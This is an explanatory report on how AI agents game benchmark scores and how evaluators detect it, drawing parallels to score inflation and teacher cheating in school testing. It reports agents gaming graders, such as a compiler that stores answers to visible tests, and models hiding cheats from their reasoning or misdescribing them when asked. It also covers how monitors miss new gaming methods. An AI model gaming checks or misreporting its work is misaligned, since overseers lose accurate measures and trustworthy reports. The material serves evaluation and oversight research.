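Simple counts can supplement a language model's review. In an earlier study of 6,390 transcripts from hacking exercises, AISI looked for runs in which the model sent fewer than two messages, since these would have suggested a lucky guess or a broken grader. It found none. It also found that one model had refused to attempt the task in about 30% of its runs, so its score was a poor measure of its ability.

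In a joint paper, CAISI, AISI and other evaluators have since set out a procedure for preparing logs, designing an automated reviewer and validating it. CAISI describes the paper in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*. AISI and Meridian Labs have also released Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for this work.

### Monitors tested against known answers

Measuring a monitor's accuracy requires runs in which it is known whether the agent gamed its score. Kezendirane created such runs with a clerical task in which an agent matches orders to delivery records. The agent sees a score equal to the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete. It can inflate the score by removing unfinished orders from the list or by marking orders complete without evidence.

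A program separates gaming from honest failure by replaying each run, undoing the suspected manipulation and recalculating the score. Suppose an agent handles half the orders correctly and scores 100%. If it dropped the other half from its list, restoring them lowers the score to 50%. If it processed every order but made honest mistakes in half of them, there is nothing to undo and the score stays at 100%.

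Kezendirane then gave several monitors a log of every action in 60 runs by a small Llama model, along with a summary of what each action changed. The model had tried to game the score in 14 runs and failed honestly in 35. Most of the others were honest successes.

| Monitor | Gaming attempts caught (of 14) | Honest failures flagged (of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Two fixed rules | 14 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, broad definition of gaming | 9 | 1 |
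| Llama 3.1 8B, narrow definition and checklist | 13 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, broad definition of gaming | 4 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, narrow definition and checklist | 2 | 4 |

Depending on the prompt, the 8B Llama monitor either missed most of the gaming or flagged most of the honest failures. Gemini separated the two better, and together with the fixed rules it caught all 14 attempts with one false alarm. More information didn't always help. When the 8B monitor used the checklist, removing the summary of changes reduced the attempts it caught from 13 to 10, but also reduced the honest failures it flagged from 20 to 10.

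The fixed rules did so well because Kezendirane wrote them for the two known methods. In another test, a scripted agent used a third method, adding extra orders to its list and completing those to raise its percentage. The rules caught none of the 25 runs. Gemini also caught none, even with a prompt that defined gaming as any action that raises the score without real progress. Of its 100 explanations, 82 mentioned the extra work, but none identified it as gaming.

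The 8B monitor, given only the log and the narrow definition, flagged all 25 runs and none of 25 similar honest failures. It cited the correct event each time, but always misinterpreted it as the agent removing orders from the list. Identifying the right command therefore doesn't show that a monitor understood it. This is a problem for tests such as HackBench, introduced in *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), in which monitors must identify the exact commands that constitute gaming in records of automated research.

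Kezendirane's study uses small agents on one artificial task, so its percentages won't carry over directly to coding benchmarks. Its transcripts are also short. Kezendirane cites a study by Martin and Roger in which advanced monitors missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity. Many transcripts from the attack on Hugging Face were longer than that.

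### Why most flags for rare gaming are false

Even a fairly accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms when gaming is rare. According to Gabor and colleagues, METR found gaming in 18 of 789 runs by GPT-5, or 2.3%, and its monitor missed 16.7% of gamed runs and wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest ones. If *p* is the share of runs that involve gaming, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

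$$\text{share of flags that are correct} = \frac{p(1-m)}{p(1-m) + (1-p)f}$$

The table applies METR's error rates to 10,000 runs. Its first row uses the rate of gamed passes that CAISI found on SWE-bench Verified, and its last uses roughly o3's rate on RE-Bench.

| Runs that involve gaming | Gamed runs caught | False alarms | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 25 | 459 | 5% |
| 2.3% | 192 | 449 | 30% |
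| 30% | 2,499 | 322 | 89% |

If gaming occurred in 0.3% of runs, about 19 of every 20 flags would be false. An evaluator who published the share of flagged runs without checking them would report 4.8%, sixteen times the true rate. Human confirmation therefore matters most when gaming is rare. Even if Cursor's reviewer raised false alarms at METR's rate, those false alarms would account for less than five percentage points of Jain's 63%.

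AISI's attempt rates of 7.8–14.1% are more sensitive to false alarms. AISI calls these rates lower bounds, but false alarms inflate them. If AISI's monitor had METR's error rates, more than half of the 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview would be false alarms. AISI revised its monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on known cases of cheating, so its false-alarm rate may well be lower, but AISI doesn't report it.

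Overall accuracy is also hard to interpret when gaming is rare. Kezendirane cites BenchShield, a tool that detects gaming with 96% accuracy from the evaluation system's records. If 2.3% of runs involved gaming, a tool that never flagged anything would be 97.7% accurate. Readers therefore need to know what share of BenchShield's test cases were gamed to judge the 96% figure.

The same arithmetic supports CAISI's advice on enforcing rules. When violations are rare, CAISI suggests finding them with automated review and removing them by hand. When they are common, it suggests adding an LLM judge to the grader to fail those runs automatically. If violations are rare, such a judge could fail more honest runs than gamed ones.

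### Reading the chain of thought

A model's reasoning can reveal a plan that its final code does not show. METR could not see o3's reasoning, so it tested this in a pilot with OpenAI. METR wrote a prompt that had a language model rate how likely each response was to involve gaming, based on the task, the reasoning and the output. OpenAI ran the prompt on 2,752 of METR's past queries to o3 and sent back the 15 highest-rated cases. METR confirmed that the flagged reasoning was about gaming. OpenAI also sent ten random cases from the remainder, which are too few to estimate how many cases of gaming this method missed.

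In AISI's tests, by contrast, models often cheated without reasoning about it in the chain of thought. Claude Opus 4.7, which sets how much it reasons before each step, rarely wrote any reasoning for the action that AISI classified as cheating. In other cases, a model reasoned about whether an action would be cheating and then took it. AISI excluded GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 from this analysis because it lacked full access to their reasoning.

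Hu and colleagues trained four small models on a leaky grader and measured how often the models' reasoning omitted or disguised a confirmed cheat. This happened in about 30% of cases for two Qwen models and nearly 100% for a Llama and a Gemma model. The reasoning usually omitted the cheat rather than disguising it, and nothing in the training had rewarded concealment. The models were much smaller than the ones AISI tested, and another language model judged their reasoning, although people checked a sample of its verdicts.

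*why do models task game*, a study mainly of DeepSeek v4 Pro, found that when models misrepresent their work, their reasoning often contains no plan to deceive. In a typical example, the model writes only that it will now summarise what it has done. The study leaves open whether the model intends to mislead or is following a habit that happens to produce false reports.

### Asking the model

Asking an agent whether it cheated is easy, but the answers are unreliable. When AISI asked models whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited, the models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat. They called the cheating wrong less than half the time. Even when they described the action accurately, they often said it was allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules.

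METR had somewhat better results with o3, which said every time METR asked that one of its gaming plans was not what the user wanted. But on some other tasks, o3 reliably said its gaming was what the user wanted. A confession is therefore useful evidence of gaming, but a denial does little to rule it out.

A model may also recognise a cheat in general but not in its own work. One model that Hu and colleagues trained could still identify the cheats as reward hacking when asked about them, but claimed to be preventing reward hacking when asked about its own use of them.

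Hu and colleagues told coding agents to check, before submitting, whether their code solved the problem or bypassed the grader, and to revise it if necessary. All the agents submitted fewer cheats, but most still submitted some. Separate reviewing agents blocked most cheats, and several let through few or none, but the strictest reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

### Penalising what the model writes

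METR warns developers against training a model with penalties for gaming detected in its reasoning. It cites OpenAI's 2025 finding that strong penalties can lead a model to keep gaming while revealing less in its reasoning. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 study that found a similar effect from penalties on the final output.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), uses an existing training run to estimate what happens when training puts direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Over the run, language about shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but solution features associated with gaming became 26% more common. The share of gaming that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

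Anyone who tracked only the model's language about gaming would have concluded that gaming had fallen by more than half. If the 26% fairly measures the increase in gaming, unmentioned gaming roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1). In a comparable run without the pressure on the reasoning, language about gaming stayed about as frequent throughout, which suggests that the pressure caused the decline. The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any released model.

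METR suggests repairing the grader when gaming is detected, instead of punishing the model. The Qwen Team monitored what the model did in each run and filtered out tasks with unclear instructions or mismatched tests. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of runs passed by gaming fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share passed without gaming rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The rise in clean passes is more reassuring than the fall in gamed ones, because undetected gaming alone could produce a fall. Undetected gaming could also inflate the share of clean passes if the monitor misclassified gamed passes as clean.

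### What to publish beside a score

CAISI recommends that evaluators publish their transcripts, or at least those for a representative subset of tasks, so that others can look for gaming. When researchers learned that agents could find fixes in a project's history, others could check how much this had affected the SWE-bench leaderboard because its logs were public. An evaluator that can't release transcripts, for example because the benchmark is private, can still describe how it ran the evaluation and reviewed the results. If it reports a low rate of gaming, the most useful detail to include is whether people confirmed the flagged cases.

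Gabor and colleagues suggest running an LLM judge over some or all of the outputs whenever a new model is tested on a coding benchmark, and having people review the outputs it flags. AISI asks evaluators to check for technical faults and refusals as well, and to share what they find.

CAISI also wants benchmark developers to state which tools and internet access an agent should have and which rules belong in the prompt. It wants them to give reviewers the intended solutions in a standard format, perhaps only on request, so that the answers don't end up online or in training data. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. It learned of the difference from their published transcripts, not from the benchmark's documentation.

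## Score inflation and its audits in school testing

School systems dealt with misleading test scores long before AI developers did. Education researchers have no transcripts of how pupils arrive at their answers, so they usually check a test by comparing its results with those of another test in the same subject. If scores rise much more on a state's own test than on the other one, some of the rise on the state test may be *score inflation*, meaning that scores rose more than pupils' knowledge did.

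### Tests as samples

In 1997 the Texas maths test for fifth graders had 52 questions, far too few to cover everything a fifth grader should know. Such a test is useful because its questions represent the rest of the subject, much as a poll of a thousand people represents a country. But Ho and Polikoff (2025) explain in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* that even a well-chosen sample of questions stops being representative once teachers can predict it and begin to favour its content in their teaching.

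Suppose a subject has 100 equally important topics and the test always covers the same 20. Pupils know 50 topics, including 10 of the tested ones, so they score 50%. Their teachers then spend more time on the tested topics and less on the rest, until pupils know 18 of the tested topics and 32 of the others. The score has risen to 90%, but pupils still know 50 topics. They would score about 50% both times on a test with questions drawn at random from all 100 topics. Researchers call a second test of this kind an *audit test*.

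Teachers have more reason to do this when their jobs or their school's future depend on the score. In 1979 the psychologist Donald Campbell wrote that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. This is now known as Campbell's law. US states had already begun to reward and punish schools for their scores when Congress passed the No Child Left Behind Act in 2001. The act required every state to test elementary pupils each year, rate schools on the results and intervene in those that did not improve enough.

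Tests are predictable partly because their makers want to compare results from one year to the next. Keeping the content and format the same and reusing some questions makes this easier. Neal (2013), in *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives*, argues that the same features that make a test reliable also let teachers coach pupils for it.

### Teaching, reallocation, coaching and cheating

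Daniel Koretz, a Harvard researcher, has done much of the work on score inflation. *Toward a framework for validating gains under high-stakes conditions* (Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton, 2001) classifies forms of test preparation by whether the score gains they produce are likely to be meaningful.

Teachers can teach the subject better or for longer. Pupils then know more, and their scores should rise on any sound test of the subject.

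*Reallocation* means shifting effort from what the test leaves out to what it covers, as in the example of the 100 topics. Whether this inflates a score depends on what teachers cut. If they move an hour from history to maths, the gain in maths can be real, though pupils learn less history. If they take the hour from an untested part of maths, the maths score rises by more than pupils' knowledge of maths.

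*Coaching* means teaching pupils to exploit features of the test that aren't part of the subject. For example, a pupil can learn to rule out the obviously wrong options in a multiple-choice question and guess among the others. This doesn't help when a question offers no options.

Cheating includes giving pupils the answers, changing their answer sheets and teaching the exact questions in advance. This can raise scores even if pupils learn nothing.

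Schools can also improve a reported figure by choosing which pupils to focus on. No Child Left Behind judged schools by the share of pupils above a pass mark, so helping a pupil just below the mark was more likely to raise that share than helping one far below it. Ho and Polikoff report some evidence that teachers favoured pupils just below the mark, but other studies found no sign of this in the scores.

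### A district and the test it had dropped

The best-known audit took place in 1990 in a large, poor urban school district, which used commercial multiple-choice tests and published each school's results. The district had used Test C until 1986, then replaced it with Test B. Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, gave Test C to 840 third graders in randomly chosen classrooms at 36 of the district's schools.

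The district reported scores as *grade equivalents*. A score of 3.7 is what a typical American pupil gets in the seventh month of third grade, so a difference of 0.1 is one month of school. The district tested its pupils at about that point in third grade. The table gives the median school's maths score.

| Year | Test | Maths score |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Test C, in its last year as the official test | 4.25 |
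| 1987 | Test B, in its first year as the official test | 3.7 |
| 1990 | Test B, official | 4.3 |
| 1990 | Test C, given by the researchers | 3.83 |
| 1990 | Test C, rescored against newer national norms | 3.7 |

Scores fell by about half a school year when the district changed tests. Part of the fall came from comparing pupils with a more recent and stronger national sample, and part probably came from teachers' unfamiliarity with the new test. The official score returned to its earlier level over the next three years. But pupils in 1990 scored about four months lower on Test C than pupils had in 1986, when teachers were preparing pupils for it. When Koretz and colleagues compared the two tests using norms of similar age, the median school scored six months lower on Test C than on Test B.

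The gap varied greatly between schools. Five of the 36 scored at least a year lower on Test C, and one scored more than three years lower. Only five scored higher, by about three months at most. The fall in Test C scores since 1986 was essentially unrelated to a school's share of poor pupils or of minority pupils, although Koretz and colleagues had expected more inflation where those shares were higher.

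To check whether the gap arose because pupils didn't try on a test without consequences, Koretz and colleagues gave other pupils a second version of Test B, with different questions, a few weeks after the official one. Scores on the two versions differed by at most one month, or two percentile points. Lack of effort or teachers' drilling of the exact official questions would have made the unofficial scores lower than the official ones. Neither seems to explain the gap, unless pupils' extra practice happened to offset the effect.

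Koretz and colleagues also wrote a test that matched Test B in content but not in format. Some questions had no answer options, and others had more than one right answer. Because such questions might be harder for any pupil, the researchers first matched the scores of the two tests in two other districts, one with low stakes and one with high stakes that used a different official test. After this adjustment, pupils in the audited district scored 15 percentile points lower on the new maths test than on Test B, and 7 points lower in reading.

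The reading results were less consistent. Scores on Test C had fallen by four months since 1986, as they had in maths, but the median school's 1990 reading scores on Tests B and C were about equal. Official reading scores had risen by only a month since the district changed tests, so there was little recent gain that could have been inflated.

These were preliminary results for one grade in one district. Phelps, a critic of this research, objects in *Source of Lake Wobegon* that neither the district nor its tests have been named, and suggests lax test security as another cause of high scores. Koretz and colleagues had promised confidentiality because the study was politically risky for the schools. Another district withdrew only weeks before testing because it feared being identified. Lax security may well have contributed, but scores raised by cheating are also inflated. Cheating in a few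 classrooms would also barely change the median school's score.

### State tests and the national test

For whole states, the usual audit test is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). The federal government gives it to a sample of pupils, and no pupil or teacher faces consequences for the results. Each pupil answers only some of a large pool of questions, and trained administrators give the test rather than the class teacher. All of this makes the test hard to prepare for.

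In 1990s Texas, pupils had to pass the state test, the TAAS, to graduate from high school, and the results affected how districts evaluated teachers and principals. Scores rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared these gains with the state's NAEP results.

The two tests use different scales, so Klein and colleagues divided each gain by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely pupils' scores are spread:

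$$\text{effect size} = \frac{\text{later mean} - \text{earlier mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

Between 1994 and 1998, white fourth graders in Texas gained 0.31 standard deviations in reading on the TAAS. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of that size moves an average pupil from the 50th percentile of the 1994 group to about the 62nd. On NAEP, the gain was 0.13, which moves the same pupil to about the 55th. The share of the state's gain that NAEP didn't confirm is

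$$1 - \frac{0.13}{0.31} = 0.58$$

or 58%. Reading scores also rose across the country in those years, and white fourth graders in Texas gained only 0.08 more than white fourth graders nationally. So at most about a quarter of the TAAS gain for this group was both real and special to Texas.

Results on the two tests differed more for black and Hispanic pupils. Their reading gains on the TAAS were larger than those of white pupils and reached 0.49 in one group, but on NAEP they gained 0.15. The reading gap between black and white fourth graders was about one standard deviation on NAEP in 1998 and had widened slightly, while on the TAAS it was about half as large and shrinking.

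The exception was fourth-grade maths, where NAEP scores rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations. This was well above the national trend, but TAAS scores rose more.

Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the TAAS. Individual pupils' scores on the TAAS maths test correlated fairly well with their scores on another maths test, at 0.46, but the correlation between school averages was only 0.02. School averages on the three unofficial tests correlated closely with one another, at 0.71 to 0.88. This pattern could happen if some schools prepared for the TAAS much more intensively than others, because preparation would raise a whole school's average but leave the order of its pupils roughly unchanged. Klein and colleagues are reluctant to generalise from 20 schools that don't represent the state.

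Later comparisons show similar differences. The table combines the Texas figures with others that Ho and Polikoff report, and the last column uses the same calculation as above.

| Comparison | Gain on state test (standard deviations) | Gain on NAEP | Share not confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, white pupils, grade 4 reading, 1994–98 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 58% |
| New York, grade 8 maths, 2005–09 | over 0.5 | under 0.1 | over 80% |
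| 26 states, 2003–05 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 75% |
| Four states, maths, per year, 1992–2003 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 44% |
| Four states, reading, per year, 1992–2003 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 67% |

More than half of the reported gain also appeared on NAEP in one of these cases, but less than a fifth did in another. Applying a standard discount to a state's reported gain therefore cannot give its real gain.

Kentucky designed its 1990s test, KIRIS, to measure much the same skills as NAEP. Koretz told Education Week (2008) that scores on the two should have moved more or less in step. Instead, Kentucky produced what he considers some of the most serious score inflation in the research literature. In *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) report that teachers attributed their schools' first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity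 with the test than to improvements in what pupils knew.

### Whether two tests should agree

The main objection to all these comparisons is that the tests cover different material. Another 2008 Education Week article attributes this view to Carey, who describes a mismatch between state and national standards. If Texas schools follow the state's own standards, their pupils should improve most on the Texas test. Klein and colleagues didn't compare the content of the TAAS and NAEP in detail, so their study can't rule out this explanation.

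But a fixed difference in content isn't enough to explain why the gains differ. If NAEP has more geometry than a state's test, pupils who are weak in geometry will do worse on NAEP in both years, and the gain will be unaffected. For the gains to differ, something must have changed on one test and not the other. Ho and Polikoff list several possibilities. Teachers may have drilled the tested material or cheated, weaker pupils may have stopped taking the state test, or pupils may have begun to try harder on it. Teachers may also have aligned their lessons with the state's standards, as the state intended.

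Koretz replies that scores can be inflated even on a well-aligned test. In Education Week, he argues that this happens whenever teachers neglect material that matters for the conclusions people draw from the scores, even if everything on the test is worth teaching. *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores* (Koretz, 2005) makes the same case with a worked example. A 2011 analysis of 138 pairs of state standards and tests, described by Ho and Polikoff, supports him, finding that the tests left out some parts of the standards year after year. A teacher could drop those parts without lowering the school's score, and a gain obtained this way would overstate mastery of the state's own standards as well as NAEP's.

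The objection is weakest against the test that Koretz and colleagues wrote for the 1990 audit, because they matched its content to the official test and the district's own curriculum. It is stronger against comparisons with NAEP, since a state can fairly say that part of the unconfirmed gain is mastery of material that NAEP gives less weight to. But parents and employers who hear that maths scores have risen probably think that students have improved at maths in general, and a broad outside test is the right way to check that.

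### Real gains under pressure

Audit tests have also confirmed that accountability can improve learning. Ho and Polikoff cite a study that used NAEP to compare states that already had accountability policies with states that adopted them because of No Child Left Behind. It found that the policies raised elementary school maths scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Evidence for reading is weaker. The National Research Council reviewed the research in 2011 and concluded that the effects on low-stakes tests tended to be small, and were effectively zero for a number of programmes. Ho and Polikoff are more positive, partly because newer studies found larger effects and because they don't regard 0.2 standard deviations as small.

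Pupils' outcomes after they leave school provide another way to audit test scores. Ho and Polikoff describe a study of Texas high schools in the 1990s that were at risk of being labelled low-performing. The threat raised their scores on the state test, and their pupils were later more likely to finish college and earned more at age 25. Coaching for a particular test could hardly have produced those later gains. In higher-performing schools the same policy had a negative effect, which the study attributes to schools moving weak pupils into categories that were exempt from the test, such as special education.

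### Finding adults who cheat

Audit tests can show that scores are inflated without showing who inflated them. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt looked for cheating by teachers and administrators in Chicago's public schools. They had every answer pupils in grades 3 to 7 gave on a standard multiple-choice test between 1993 and 2000, along with each pupil's scores from earlier and later years.

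Their method looks for two signals in each classroom. One is a large gain that disappears. If a teacher changes the answers, pupils' scores jump, but the pupils know no more than before and do badly the following year. Jacob and Levitt ranked each classroom's gain against others in the same subject, grade and year, and calculated

$$\text{SCORE} = g_{\text{this year}}^2 + (1 - g_{\text{next year}})^2$$

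where *g* is the classroom's percentile rank, from 0 to 1. A classroom with an average gain in both years gets 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. One at the 95th percentile this year and the 10th next year gets 0.90 + 0.81 = 1.71. If a talented teacher produces the first gain and pupils then make average progress, the result is 0.90 + 0.25 = 1.15.

The other signal is a suspicious pattern of answers, for which they combined four measures:

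- the least likely block of identical answers to consecutive questions, given each pupil's background and other scores
- how alike the pupils' answers were across the whole test
- whether the answers were much more alike on some questions than on others
- whether pupils missed easy questions but got hard ones right

Suspicious answers and unusual score changes can each arise by chance, but they rarely coincide in honest classrooms. If the two signals were unrelated, only 0.25% of classrooms would be in the top 5% on both, but on a typical test more than 1% were. The signals were only weakly related in most of the data, but the share of classrooms with unusual score changes rose steeply among those with the most suspicious answers. Jacob and Levitt treated the excess as cheating. They estimated that adults cheated on at least one of the four tests in 3.4% to 5.6% of classrooms each year, depending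 on the cutoffs used.

The true figure is probably higher. Jacob and Levitt altered answers in real data to see what the method would miss. When they corrected three consecutive answers for a quarter of a class, the method caught the change only 4% of the time. It caught fewer than 60% of cases even when they corrected six answers for half the class. When they simulated a good teacher who achieved gains of that size honestly, it raised a false alarm in only 2% of cases. They also didn't count cases where someone had apparently filled in questions that pupils left blank, a common practice that they couldn't prove was improper.

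In 2002 the Chicago school system let them test their method. A few weeks after the spring test, it retested more than 100 classrooms under conditions that ruled out teacher cheating. The table shows the average gains since spring 2001, in points on the test's scale.

| Classrooms | Reading, official test | Reading, retest | Maths, official test | Maths, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely to have cheated | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
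| Suspicious answers, no large gain | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Large gain, no suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |
| All Chicago classrooms | 14.3 | no retest | 16.9 | no retest |

The classrooms under most suspicion lost more than half of their reading gain. Classrooms with large gains and ordinary answers kept nearly all of theirs, which is strong evidence that the method can distinguish cheating from good teaching. Teachers in the second row seem to have cheated to hide poor results, since their pupils had learned only about half as much as the average Chicago pupil. The gains of 24 randomly chosen classrooms fell only slightly, from 14.5 to 12.2 points for reading and maths combined. The school system used the results to begin disciplinary action against teachers, principals and other staff.

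This kind of cheating can explain only a small part of a city's rising average. If 5% of classrooms inflated their reading scores by 16.2 points (the drop shown in the table's first row), the city's average would rise by 0.05 × 16.2, or about 0.8 points, which is about 6% of a typical year's gain. Undetected cheating would add to this, but large citywide inflation would have to come mostly from other sources, such as reallocation and coaching.

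Teachers cheated more when the stakes rose. In 1996 Chicago began to put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national norm in reading, and it soon required pupils in some grades to pass the test before moving up. In classrooms well below average, probation raised the rate of detected cheating on a given test by about 0.4 percentage points and the promotion rule raised it by about 0.65, from a base of 1.1%. Above-average classrooms, where few pupils were at risk, showed no significant change. Cheating also depended on opportunity. Teachers who tested their own pupils were about 50% more likely to cheat than those who swapped classes. The rate was 65% lower in classrooms with two grades, where a teacher would have needed two sets of answers to cheat.

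Investigators who have the original answer sheets can also count erasures. In 1996 the test's publisher found up to five times as many erasures at Stratfield, an award-winning elementary school in Connecticut, as at other schools in the district. Of the erasures at Stratfield, 89% changed a wrong answer to a right one. Pupils scored significantly lower when they retook the test. The most serious legal consequences came in Atlanta, where, as Ho and Polikoff report, 11 teachers were convicted on racketeering charges after a cheating scandal.

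Jacob and Levitt argue that a school system could greatly reduce this kind of cheating at fairly low cost by adopting safeguards like those used for college admissions tests. Chicago delivered the test to schools a week or two early and, after testing, let staff erase stray marks from the answer sheets and darken faint ones. Better security would not stop teachers from dropping material that the test leaves out.

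### Audit questions inside the live test

A state can't use NAEP to identify which of its schools have inflated scores. NAEP doesn't cover every grade or take place every year, and it gives no results for individual schools. A separate audit test in every school would reduce teaching time, and pupils might not take it seriously.

In 2010 Koretz and Anton Béguin proposed *self-monitoring assessments*, in which the official test includes its own audit questions. Ho and Polikoff describe two kinds. A *content audit item* covers part of the subject that the test normally neglects. If teachers have stopped teaching that material, pupils will do badly on the question. A *style audit item* covers familiar material in an unfamiliar form. For example, if the test always shows the graph of a straight line and asks for its slope, an audit item might give a table of values instead. Pupils who understand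 slope should manage both, but those who have only practised the usual question may fail the new one.

Suppose pupils at two schools both get 80% of the ordinary questions right, but on the audit items the first school's pupils get 70% and the second's get 50%. The audit items may be harder for everyone, so a 10-point gap alone isn't evidence of inflation. But both schools had the same questions, so the extra 20 points at the second school need another explanation, and narrow preparation is a likely one. This comparison shows which schools have more inflation than others, but not how much inflation they all share.

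Audit items have to be unpredictable, because teachers will prepare for any that return every year, and those items will then stop working as an audit. Test makers must therefore keep writing new ones, and the material these cover has often been neglected because it is expensive to test. An official test also has little room for extra items. Koretz and colleagues concluded in 2016 that the approach was promising in theory but faced substantial practical constraints.

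Neal would use a separate test for each job. One would stay much the same from year to year, so that it could measure progress, but would have no consequences for teachers or schools. Evaluators would use the other to judge teachers and schools, and its content and format would change so much each year that only teaching the whole subject would be good preparation. Its scores wouldn't need to be comparable over time, because evaluators would judge each school by whether its pupils did better than other pupils who had similar scores the year before.

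## Held-out tests for AI agents

Evaluators can check whether an agent's score is inflated by comparing it with the score on a test that nobody has prepared for. They can regrade the finished program with tests the agent never saw, or test the same skill on problems that are unpublished or newer than the model. The drop in score is often only a rough estimate of the inflation, because held-out tests tend to be harder as well as unfamiliar.

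Held-out tests predate AI agents. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) recounts a 2023 finding by Narayanan and Kapoor that GPT-4 could regularly solve easy problems from the contest site Codeforces only if they were added to the site before September 5, 2021. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) reports that models were up to 16 points less accurate on unpublished questions than on a public benchmark.

### SpecBench

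Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, set agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small data parser (about 1,500 lines in the reference solution) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000 lines). The agent gets a written specification, unfinished starter code and a set of visible tests, each of which checks one feature. It can run these tests and revise its code many times. Zhao and colleagues then run held-out tests that combine the features, as real use would. A task has 59 visible and 93 held-out tests on average. The held-out tests check only what the specification already requires, and a reference solution passes both sets. The measure is

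$$\text{gap} = \text{visible pass rate} - \text{held-out pass rate}$$

In one task, the agent has to write a database. The visible tests check separately that it can join two tables, group the results and filter the groups. One agent wrote separate code for each operation and passed every visible test. A held-out test joined employees to departments, grouped them by a column from the joined table and filtered the groups. The program failed this test because its grouping code couldn't find that column. It passed only 35% of the held-out tests, a gap of 65 points. Zhao and colleagues don't consider this deliberate. The figure is coarse because the task has only 11 held-out tests, so each one moves the score by about nine points.

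On another task, a 97-point gap between visible and held-out test scores was clearly the result of gaming. An agent asked to write a C compiler produced a program that stored the correct outputs for the visible tests in a table and looked them up. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program directing the run kept whichever version did best on the visible tests, so it discarded the real compiler.

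Every model scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests, but held-out scores varied widely, and the gap between the two grew with task size. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. But task size explains only about a fifth of the variation. More time didn't reliably close the gap, and more thorough visible tests had mixed effects. Adding tests that combined features cut the database task's average gap from 35 points to 9, but the compiler task's gap grew by 25 points.

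Zhao and colleagues also found smaller gaps between visible and held-out scores for models that score higher on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, and concluded that less capable models game more. The data show only that stronger models write programs that pass more held-out tests, because all the models scored near 100% on the visible tests, which makes the gap roughly 100 minus the held-out score. A weak model that tries and fails to make its features work together can have the same gap as one that cheats. When Zhao and colleagues read a sample of the programs, they found few deliberate exploits.

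An existing compiler, written by Claude Opus 4.6 under human supervision and not tuned to SpecBench, gives some idea of how large the gap can be without reward hacking. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Nearly all its failures were on invalid programs that it should have rejected, because the tests used in its development contained only valid ones. Agents working alone on this task had a median gap of 55 points. Subtracting 14.5 leaves about 40 points to explain, though less skilled honest work would probably have a larger gap than this compiler. Zhao and colleagues don't subtract the 14.5 points and count them as reward hacking too.

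### New and private coding problems

*SWE-rebench* (2025) describes a system that continually turns recent GitHub issues into tasks and flags any result where the issue is older than the model. A table in the paper compares models on SWE-bench Verified and on issues from March and April 2025.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | New issues | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 version | 39.7% | 21.3% | 18.4 |
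| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 version | 35.2% | 21.9% | 13.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 11.2% | 6.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.0% | 12.2% | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.3% | 9.3% | 2.0 |

Score inflation can't explain all of these drops. Engineers vetted SWE-bench Verified by hand, while software selected the new tasks and let some faulty ones through. *The Verification Horizon* reports that when the Qwen Team ran one of its models on SWE-rebench tasks, the tasks the model never solved were badly specified much more often than the ones it usually solved.

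Comparing gains instead of scores removes any fixed difference in difficulty, as in the school studies. *SWE-rebench* doesn't compare gains, but it reports the figures needed to do so. The March version of DeepSeek-V3 scored 4.5 points higher than the December version on SWE-bench Verified. It scored 0.6 points lower on the new issues and 2.6 points higher on a separate set from January 2025. The average gain on these two sets was 1 point, less than a quarter of the apparent improvement on SWE-bench Verified, although given the variation between runs, the true gain could be about 3 points.

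*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) reports an even larger drop, with the same method fixing 43.2% of the issues in SWE-bench but 19.25% of newer ones. Agents fixed 22.96% of the newer issues in projects that SWE-bench also uses and 18.89% in other projects, even though the SWE-bench projects were about three times as large. Familiarity with the projects may therefore explain a few points of the drop, but probably not most of it.

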